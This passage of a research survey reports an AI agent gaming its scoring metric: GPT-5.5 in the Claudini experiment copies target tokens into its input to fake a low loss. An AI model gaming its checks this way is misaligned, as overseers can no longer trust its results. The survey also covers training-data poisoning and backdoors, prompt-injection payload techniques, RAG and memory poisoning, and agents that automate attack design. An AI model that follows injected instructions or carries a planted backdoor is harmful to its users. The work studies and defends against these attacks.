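The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. With the same poison and amount of clean text, the file-path backdoor's final success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite pattern for a planted bias towards one of two rival companies. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The two studies differ in planted behaviour, training data and model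 size, so either pattern could fail to hold for larger models.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data directly into the training set. In 2023 it was still unclear how an outsider would get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways.

The first attack exploits image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions. Many creators publish datasets this way because storing and sharing hundreds of millions of images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images later, and some of the domain names lapse in the meantime. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can serve different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about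 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, they bought several lapsed domains for each dataset, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the model trained on it gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

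The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does, so the user's software can reject a substituted picture. Six datasets adopted hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But the check also rejects pictures that someone has only resized or compressed again. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who requires exact matches would lose more than half of the remaining images, which may be why three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes.

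The second way is through Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots, and the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before an article's turn could enter the snapshot and stay there after volunteers had corrected the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without making any edits, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. These estimates don't account for Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing, which would lower them.

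The paper proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot until it included trusted moderators' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

How much poisoned Wikipedia text reaches a model depends on how much Wikipedia the developer uses. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open model, which would let an attacker poison up to 0.27% of the training data. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open corpus. The same attack would reach about 0.004% of those documents. That is still far more than 250 documents, which would be enough if an attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share.

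### Hubs, user feedback and outside labelling

Public hubs give an attacker a much more direct route. Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model or a dataset, and someone who publishes a model controls all of its training, so the amount of poison is no obstacle. The attacker's main problem is getting people to adopt the model. Good benchmark results help, and a backdoor needn't spoil them. Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average across 18 benchmarks, while making the malicious call on at least 99.7% of triggered requests. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* considers benchmarks whose poisoned labels match the outputs the attacker wants, so the backdoor itself can raise the reported score.

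Attackers can reach later stages of training through user feedback and outside labelling services. Abbas and colleagues note that developers often compile instruction data from user submissions or crowdsourcing, and an attacker could also work as a paid annotator. Less clean training follows these stages to weaken the poison, and the datasets are small enough for a few hundred examples to matter. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that companies often check this data by hand. For preference labels, the share of poisoned data may still matter. Abbas and colleagues cite PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark in which the effect of poisoning had a log-linear relationship with the percentage of poisoned comparisons. Souly and colleagues describe infiltration through outside contractors as less well studied than poisoning the web, and they don't estimate its cost.

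### From planted text to training data

Someone who posts text on the open web has no say in whether a developer collects it. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on ordinary web pages, where many sites let strangers write. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they replaced comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the public tools that produced Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the training set is

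0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013.

The first number is the share of pages with comments. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software reduced the page to plain text, and the third is the share of those that passed the filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, if the sites accepted every one.

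These figures are probably too low for a real attack, because the number 250 comes from a study with much longer documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. Matching Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and therefore over 200,000 posts. Graf and colleagues' training tests suggest that the effect would be modest. In their largest model, about 520,000 poisoned tokens shifted the preference between rival companies by 11.2 percentage points before instruction tuning and 2.3 afterwards.

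Poisoning through advertisements can fail completely. Advertisements also put an outsider's text on many pages, but they usually load only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, saves pages without running their code, so it doesn't capture the text of those advertisements.

Filtering removes more planted comments than any other step. Rules about length, repetition and blocked sites kept 28.8% of pages with planted comments, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality score kept 47.1% of what remained, or about 5.5% overall. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Another developer's filters could keep a quite different share, and they could remove most of an attacker's text at once if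 it all shares a feature they penalise.

Deduplication made no difference in this test because each comment sat on a different page. It would matter more against an attacker who published the same document many times, because removing exact copies would leave only one. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting destroyed the gibberish attack, the one for which 250 documents are known to be enough, but preserved about two thirds of planted claims.

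The developer may also use only some of the text that passes. Zhang and colleagues trained on roughly 5% of the full Dolma corpus. For a sample that size to include 250 poisoned documents, the corpus would have to contain about 5,000. Developers may also repeat sources they consider reliable, which helps the attacker if the poison is in one of them.

Attackers also can't control the order in which a model trains on its data. The main experiments spread the poisoned data evenly, so the models trained on it until the end of pretraining. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase that gives extra weight to high-quality text. If the poisoned data is left out of this phase, a long stretch of clean training would follow it, which weakened the language-switching backdoor. Poisoned data that is included would come late in training, and its effect might last longer. Hu and colleagues list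 the effect of this phase as an open question.

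## Composing prompt-injection payloads

Unlike poisoning, prompt injection works on a finished model, so an attacker can prepare a payload for a system that is already in use.

In direct injection, the attacker types the payload into the system, for example as a customer chatting with a shop's assistant. In indirect injection, the attacker hides it in something the system will later read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a code file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues with formalising the indirect form. Indirect injection suits preparation because the attacker may never contact the victim's system.

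### One stream for instructions and data

An email assistant works from at least three texts: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails themselves. Software joins them into one sequence of tokens, with markers where each part begins, and the model computes

P( next token | developer's instructions, user's request, emails ).

Everything to the right of the bar enters the same calculation, and nothing in that calculation guarantees that the first two parts take priority. During training, the model learns that it should usually obey text after some markers and usually not obey text after others, but other cues can outweigh those markers. A language model receives instructions and data through a single channel, whereas a database can accept commands and data through separate ones, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains.

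*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held that year. One of the most common attack strategies was to wrap new instructions in text that imitated the markers around the developer's instructions. Variants worked on all 22 models and for every harmful behaviour in the contest.

Teaching the model to ignore every instruction it finds in data would make it much less useful. A user may want the model to do what a colleague's email asks, or to install a program by following its documentation. The same sentence can be a legitimate instruction in one task and an attack in another, and the model has to infer which from context. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

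### What a payload has to do

An indirect payload works only if four steps succeed in order. It has to reach the model's context, the text the model is currently processing. The model has to treat it as an instruction instead of as material to summarise. The instruction then has to override the user's task or fit in with it. Finally, the system has to permit the action, since no wording will make an assistant that can't send email forward one. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones succeeded, the payload works 8% of the time.

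Most tests place the payload where the model is certain to read it, so their success rates don't account for the chance that a real payload never reaches the model.

A payload that fits in with the agent's task probably succeeds more easily than one that tries to override it. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the payload makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The researchers did not vary how closely the action matched the task, so their results don't show how much a close match helps.

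The payloads usually also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer, which lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the criteria in only about 53% of those cases, giving an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's final answer met the criteria in 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the harmful action. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered afterwards would therefore succeed more often than the overall rates suggest.

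Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, express the attacker's work as a function. The user's task consists of an instruction s_t and data x_t, and the application returns f(s_t ⊕ x_t), where f is the model and ⊕ means joining two texts. The attacker has a task of their own, with instruction s_e and data x_e, and replaces the original data with

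x̃ = A( x_t, s_e, x_e ),

aiming for f(s_t ⊕ x̃) to carry out the attacker's task. For example, an employer's software might ask a model whether an applicant has enough experience. That question is s_t, the text of the résumé is x_t, and the injected task is to answer yes. A is the method the applicant uses to combine the résumé with the injected task.

The simplest method adds the injected task to the end of the résumé. Three others each put separating text before the task: special characters that suggest a break, a statement that earlier instructions no longer apply, or a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. A fifth method combines these. Liu and colleagues tested all five with ten models and seven tasks. The combined method was consistently effective and outperformed the others. The separating text helps make the model treat the payload as an instruction and drop the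 original task, while s_e and x_e determine what it does next.

The inputs to A don't include the user's instruction s_t, because the attacker in this study knows neither the instruction nor the model. The payload therefore has to work with whatever the user asks. This resembles printing an object that fools a camera from any angle, and an attacker can approach it the same way, by testing each payload against many plausible instructions and keeping the one with the best average result.

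### Documents that the system has to find

Reaching the context is harder when the system searches a collection and reads only a few of the documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software adds to the model's input the k passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A planted passage p must therefore meet two conditions for a question q:

1. similarity(q, p) > the similarity between q and the k-th best genuine passage;
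2. f(q, the retrieved passages) = the attacker's answer.

Suppose the system retrieves three passages, and the best genuine ones have similarity scores of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78 with the query. A planted passage scoring 0.80 takes third place and enters the model's context with two genuine passages that may contradict it. A planted passage scoring 0.75 is not retrieved. Three planted passages scoring above 0.84 would displace all the genuine ones.

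The size of the collection hardly matters, because a planted passage competes only with the genuine passages closest to the question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of this attack, added five malicious texts for each chosen question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions, while five earlier methods stayed below 70%. Some training backdoors have also been found to need a fixed number of documents regardless of the size of the training set, but here the attacker has to write new texts for every question.

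The two conditions are hard to meet together. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which does not change the answer, while a persuasive passage may share few words with the question. One attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) joins the question to text that gives the wrong answer and explains away the right one. The explanation helps when the model also reads genuine passages. Because the text was tied to one question, the system still answered related questions correctly. A second version uses a language model to write a coherent false account that can also cover related questions. *RevPRAG* (2024) summarises an older approach that changes individual tokens to make a passage more similar to a whole set of expected questions.

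A planted passage doesn't need to contain an instruction. If it states a falsehood and the model repeats it, the model has used the document as the model's developer intended, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent this.

The same two conditions apply to agents that store past conversations and look them up later. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, count an attack as successful only if the agent retrieves the corrupted memory and its answer is close enough to the attacker's chosen concept. They altered only images that the user shares, which an attacker might reach through a compromised image server or a malicious software component on the phone. They prepared the images on three public image encoders, using 1,000 steps of the kind of feature matching described earlier for commercial image-reading models. They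 had no access to the target's encoder or memory.

Across five memory systems, the attack succeeded 61.6% of the time when it replaced an image in a conversation whose text described the real event, and 58.4% of the time when the image came with no earlier context. Bouzidi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that remembers a meal as free of an allergen when the original photograph showed the allergen. The similar rates suggest that accurate text does little to protect against a false image, although the two tests used different images and questions.

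### Writing and improving payloads

Most of the public evidence concerns payloads that people wrote by hand. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants entered a payload, read the agent's response and revised the payload before submitting it for judging. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 overlapping strategies. The most successful was fake reasoning, which imitates the model's own thoughts. Its success rate was 4.3%, only modestly above the 3.2% average for all attempts. Telling the model to suspend critical thinking worked 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time.

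Some templates did much better than these averages. One presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. Across 63 nearly identical versions, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all the successful versions came from one participant. Adapting such a template to a new target may take only a few changed words.

Attackers can automate the revision by having a language model propose payloads, trying them and returning the results to the model for another round. They can also train the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a payload succeeds. If they have the target's parameters or a substitute model, they can optimise the payload's tokens, as in GCG.

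Shade, a tool from the AI security company Gray Swan, combines search, reinforcement learning and insights from human testers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for two versions of Shade, the newer of which was trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table covers models with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards against injection.

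| Model | Older version, attempts | Older version, scenarios | Newer version, attempts | Newer version, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Better preparation by the attacker raised the success rate on Opus 5 by a factor of 34. A low rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker, as with the image defences that withstood only badly tuned attacks. Gray Swan had trained both versions of the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, which Anthropic considers far more generous to the attacker than real conditions.

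The models are harder to compare because Anthropic also counted answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives a request when a separate safeguard suspects misuse for hacking. All the newer version's successes against Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Opus 5 and Fable 5 followed some payloads themselves. In July, before Anthropic included these substitutions, the older version had succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5. Its rate on Sonnet 5, which passed no requests to Opus 4.8 in that test, stayed at 0.3%.

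### What the attacker knows and where they practise

An attacker who knows more about the target can write a more precise payload. One who knows only that an assistant handles email can describe the wanted action in general terms and hope the model works out how to perform it. One who knows the right tool's name and the message's identifier can spell out the exact call. Dziemian and colleagues gave their participants this advantage by showing them the whole conversation before the payload and the tools the agent had used so far, though not the full tool definitions. They also told participants which action to cause.

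A real attacker would have to discover these details first, so the researchers regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This bound holds for attackers as skilled as the participants, but the results with Shade show how much better a stronger attacker can do. Some of these details are also easy to find, since anyone can install an open-source agent and read its prompts and tool definitions, or sign up for a commercial assistant and study how it behaves with their own email.

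The format of the model's input also matters. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful payloads on other models, ready-made tool calls, fake formatting and fake conversation turns each worked about 30% of the time. Fake reasoning had been the most successful strategy in the competition, but it worked 27% of the time in these reruns. The researchers suggest this may be because models expect reasoning in different formats.

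Attackers who want to avoid testing on the target need a substitute model, and a robust one works much better. The researchers reran 2,679 payloads, and the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Payloads that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a model with public parameters, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the difference is due to selection, because the 44 were the few successes among about 12,000 attempts. Participants could also reuse what had worked on one model against another.

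Choosing between practising offline and sending queries that a provider can log is harder for prompt injection than usual, because payloads prepared on an open model may fail on the most robust commercial ones. Practising on a related model is a compromise. Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on newer ones.

### One attempt or many

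Published success rates differ in what they count. In the 2025 competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives average success rates of 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct injection, measured as shares of user sessions.

In Dziemian and colleagues' later competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They chose to submit 67,634 payloads for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

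The figures for Opus 4.5 alone range from 0.5% to 63%. The last three rows below come from a Gray Swan benchmark that used attacks described as very strong in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the figure counts | Rate for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the later competition | 0.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% (13 of 37) |
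| Reruns of payloads that had worked on some model | 2.5% |
| One strong attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 strong attacks | 33.6% |
| At least one success in 100 strong attacks | 63% |

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would give a 38% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99% after 100, by the same calculation as for the ten candidate inputs earlier. The measured rates are lower, especially after 100 attempts, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports an extreme case. When Shade attacked agents that operate a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

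The more useful figure depends on the attacker. An attacker who plants one payload on a public page gets one attempt on each agent that reads it. At a 0.5% success rate, a page that 10,000 agents read would compromise about 50 of them, though copies of the same model doing similar tasks may well resist or follow the payload together. An attacker targeting a particular victim cares about the chance of succeeding at least once, and may get many attempts if failures go unnoticed. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

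Dziemian and colleagues reran successful payloads on the same models, and many failed. For the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again.

### What developers publish

Older benchmarks mostly use fixed payloads. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, places payloads in the tool results of agents working on 97 everyday tasks. Its original attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. Fixed payloads become outdated quickly because developers can train against them while attackers switch to new ones. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the benchmark built from the 2025 competition because its models were scoring close to the maximum.

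Its replacement, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 payloads chosen because they transferred well between models. Anthropic published these results in July 2026. The middle column of the table is calculated from the first, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
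|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Attacks succeeded more often against the smaller GPT-5.6 models, reaching 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna after 15 attempts. These figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the test conditions did not obviously favour Claude. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. However, the newer version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in more than 90% of attempts, so the model's 2.0% measures only its resistance to a particular set of payloads.

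Anthropic's figures for complete products are lower still. In July it reported results from ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments. Opus 5 followed the payload in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with its strongest safeguards. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.23%. In September, one attack on Fable 5 got through those safeguards after the system had handed the task to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test covered, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

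OpenAI publishes less about repeated attempts. Its GPT-5.2 system card includes injection benchmarks but no rates for repeated attempts, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat found a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks on the connectors that link the model to other services. The GPT-5.6 card reports low failure rates for direct injection and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

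VentureBeat found no published injection results from Google for the Gemini 3 models. The best public evidence comes from Dziemian and colleagues, whose selected payloads worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried each payload once, and many came from attacks on less robust models, so an attacker who targeted Gemini 3 Pro and tried repeatedly would have a higher success rate.

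Public challenges have the same limits as the developers' tests. Willison (2026) discusses one in which all 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant failed. With 95% confidence, the success rate of similar attempts is below about 0.05%. That bound doesn't apply to better-prepared attackers, and Willison still advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

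## AI agents that design attacks

A language model can write adversarial content, as Shade does when it writes a payload to hide in a code file. An AI agent can also write the algorithm that produces such content, such as a better version of GCG, the token-swapping search described earlier. A payload suits particular tasks and models and may stop working after an update, but an attacker can rerun the algorithm on any model whose gradients they can compute.

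Writing content requires less access, because the attacker only has to see how the target responds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds. The agent eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter, written in ordinary code, that checked the model's output. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences kept the success rate of fixed, hand-written injections near zero on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but newly generated injections succeeded against four of them.

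Automating the design of algorithms took longer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences and found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that attacks tailored to a defence "cannot be automated". In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) partly automated them with a program that searched over combinations of reusable building blocks supplied by people. On 10 of 24 defended models, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. *L-AutoDA* (2024) used a language model to write the code for label-only attacks, but limited it to a single function and 20 rounds of ten candidates.

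### The Claudini experiment

The researchers behind *Claudini*, which appeared in March 2026, gave a coding agent much more freedom. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, started with working versions of 33 published attacks, their scores, and a script that tests any new method on a fixed compute budget. It then repeated four steps:

1. It read the existing code and results.
2. It wrote a new variant of the attack algorithm.
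3. It submitted the variant for testing.
4. It used the score to decide what to try next.

Each new method joined the library, so later rounds could build on it.

The practice task was to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. A random sequence has no meaning for a method to exploit, so a good score depends on how well the method searches. The score was the token-forcing loss, averaged over the ten tokens, and each attack could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The agent ran 100 experiments on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, moving to the next model when progress stalled.

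For comparison, the researchers ran Optuna, a standard program for tuning numerical settings, on the 25 best published methods, with 100 trials for each. By its sixth experiment, the agent had beaten the best of those 2,500 trials, and it eventually reached a loss less than a tenth of that trial's.

Results on new random targets were less one-sided. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) for the published method with the best overall average, the best published method on each model, and one of the agent's two best methods.

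| Model | Best published method overall | Best published method on this model | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.27 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in practice) | 1.86 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (not used in practice) | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 2.51 | | 1.85 |

The agent's method has the better average mainly because of large gains on Qwen and Llama-3. On Llama-2, it did worse than plain GCG (4.15), even though the agent had practised on that model.

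### The test on a hardened model

The researchers then tried the methods on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted. The test used 50 everyday instructions, each with some untrusted text. The researchers extended that text with an instruction to print one fixed word, followed by 20 optimised tokens. An attack succeeded if the model printed the word instead of doing the user's task.

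The best methods from Opus 4.6 and from Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, succeeded on all 50 instructions. GPT-5.5's best method succeeded on 92%, and the best tuned published method on 82%. On a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, Kimi's best method reached 92% and Opus's 84%. A perfect score on 50 cases is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 94%.

Each attack on the large model could use 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost three hours for one attack, or about six days for all 50.

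None of the three practice models belongs to Meta-SecAlign's family, so the algorithms worked beyond the models they were designed on. However, the researchers computed every set of 20 tokens on Meta-SecAlign itself, with white-box access, so this result doesn't show that adversarial inputs transfer between models. They also fed the tokens to the model directly, without checking that the sequences would survive conversion to text and back, so some might fail if an attacker had to submit them as text. The attacks only had to make the model print a fixed word, which is a simpler goal than making an agent send money or change a file.

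### Where the gains came from

Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known ideas. The agent's first method merged several descendants of GCG and lowered the loss only to 5.24. A later method combined two published techniques, ADC and LSGM, and reached 0.54 with some tuning. ADC keeps a blend of many tokens at each position and narrows it towards a single token as more of the output becomes correct. LSGM rescales the gradient inside the model so that the part that bypasses each layer counts for more. The agent then merged two of its own variants of ADC and tried 46 versions that differed only in their numerical settings, which lowered the loss to 0.12. Kimi K2.6 also arrived at the combination of ADC and LSGM in a separate run.

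The agent rarely came up with new ideas. Most were ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random, and the best method that used one reached only 0.37. The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged invention, because every experiment was a complete attack run and the agent could not easily test half-formed ideas. They therefore regard the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

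The agents also depended heavily on the library. When Opus 4.6 started with GCG alone, its best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with all 33 methods. A loss of 0.12 corresponds to a probability of about 89% for each wanted token and 30% for all ten in a row. At 2.12, the figures are 12% and less than one in a billion. GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 with the library to 6.03 without it.

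Even the 2.12 figure partly reflects published work. The agents still had internet access, and Opus 4.6 used it to find another published method and download a small model to run it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

### Breaking defences from their code

*Claudini* measures how well agents improve an attack that researchers have already set up. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can set up an attack itself. It contains 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. The agent breaks the defence if the classifier's accuracy on them is less than half its original level.

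In the headline results from March 2025, one agent broke 21% of research defences and a different agent broke 75% of exercise-style ones. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the version of the paper published that July.

| Agent | Research defences | Exercise-style defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
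| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 of the 51 research defences, and 29 of those failures came before it had obtained any gradients. It got 31 defences running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single FGSM step worked on 13, and a multi-step attack broke 11. No agent in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. These problems have more to do with handling messy code than with designing attacks, so scores from 2025 probably understate what later coding agents can do.

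### What automation saves and what it still needs

AI agents mainly save expert labour. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had to study each defence and adjust the attack by hand. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. The *Claudini* agents ran on subscriptions costing $20 to $200, with five data-centre chips for each run. GPT-5.5's experiments took about 19 minutes each, so 100 of them took about 32 hours, or 160 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $320. This estimate excludes the human work of assembling the library, choosing the practice task and writing the scoring script.

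Access is still a constraint, because an attacker without the target's gradients has to rely on transfer from a substitute. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a different kind of attack, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write payloads. Payloads prepared against versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, succeeded up to 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at most 8% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, and never on Claude Haiku 4.5. Training the attacking model on Luna's own responses raised the success rate on Luna to between 36% and 40%, so an attacker who can query a closed model many times can make up for some of the missing access.

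The loop also needs a measure of success that an agent can't satisfy in an unintended way. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 discovered that the 15 input tokens left room for a copy of the ten target tokens. Starting from that copy gave a test loss of 0.04, the lowest of any agent, although the algorithm itself was no better. Against Meta-SecAlign, the same method did worse than the best tuned published method.

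A useful measure should also show partial progress. The token-forcing loss falls gradually while an attack is still failing, so an agent can tell which changes help. Recording only success or failure gives little guidance against a strong defence. When Shilov and colleagues trained an attacking model on their own defended version of GPT-OSS-20B, only 3.2% of its training attempts succeeded. After training, it succeeded 3% of the time against that defence, while an attacker trained on a weaker defence reached 10%.

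Some attacks take a lot of time and effort to test. To score a poisoned dataset, an agent would have to train a model on it. To score a printed object, someone would have to make and photograph it or simulate the conditions. Automation should therefore save the most effort on attacks that a computer can test in minutes.

### Running the same loop on a defence

*Claudini* argues that defenders should run these loops themselves, and that a claim of robustness is credible only if the defence survives one. An agent can do much of the tuning that was missing from the faulty evaluations of image defences described earlier.

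Shilov and colleagues, whose team includes *Claudini*'s lead author, did this with a defence that learns how much attention each part of a model should give to untrusted text. GPT-5.6 Sol adapted *Claudini*'s best attack to this defence over 50 rounds. The researchers then ran the adapted attack on 100 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks, where it succeeded if it triggered the attacker's chosen action. The table gives the computation needed to succeed on half the tasks.

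| Benchmark | Undefended model or earlier defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ operations | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

The new defence still failed on half the tasks within the budget, but it made the attack roughly three times as expensive. This result is more informative than a low success rate against fixed payloads, although a longer search might find a cheaper attack. Shilov and colleagues accept that no finite test can prove a defence secure, because attackers can adapt after seeing it.

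A loop can also show developers what to repair. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent looked for weaknesses in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, running on three Chinese models. Before writing each attack, the agent had to state why it should work and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. It kept only explanations that at least three trials confirmed. One was that a series of edits, each harmless alone, can together remove a security check.

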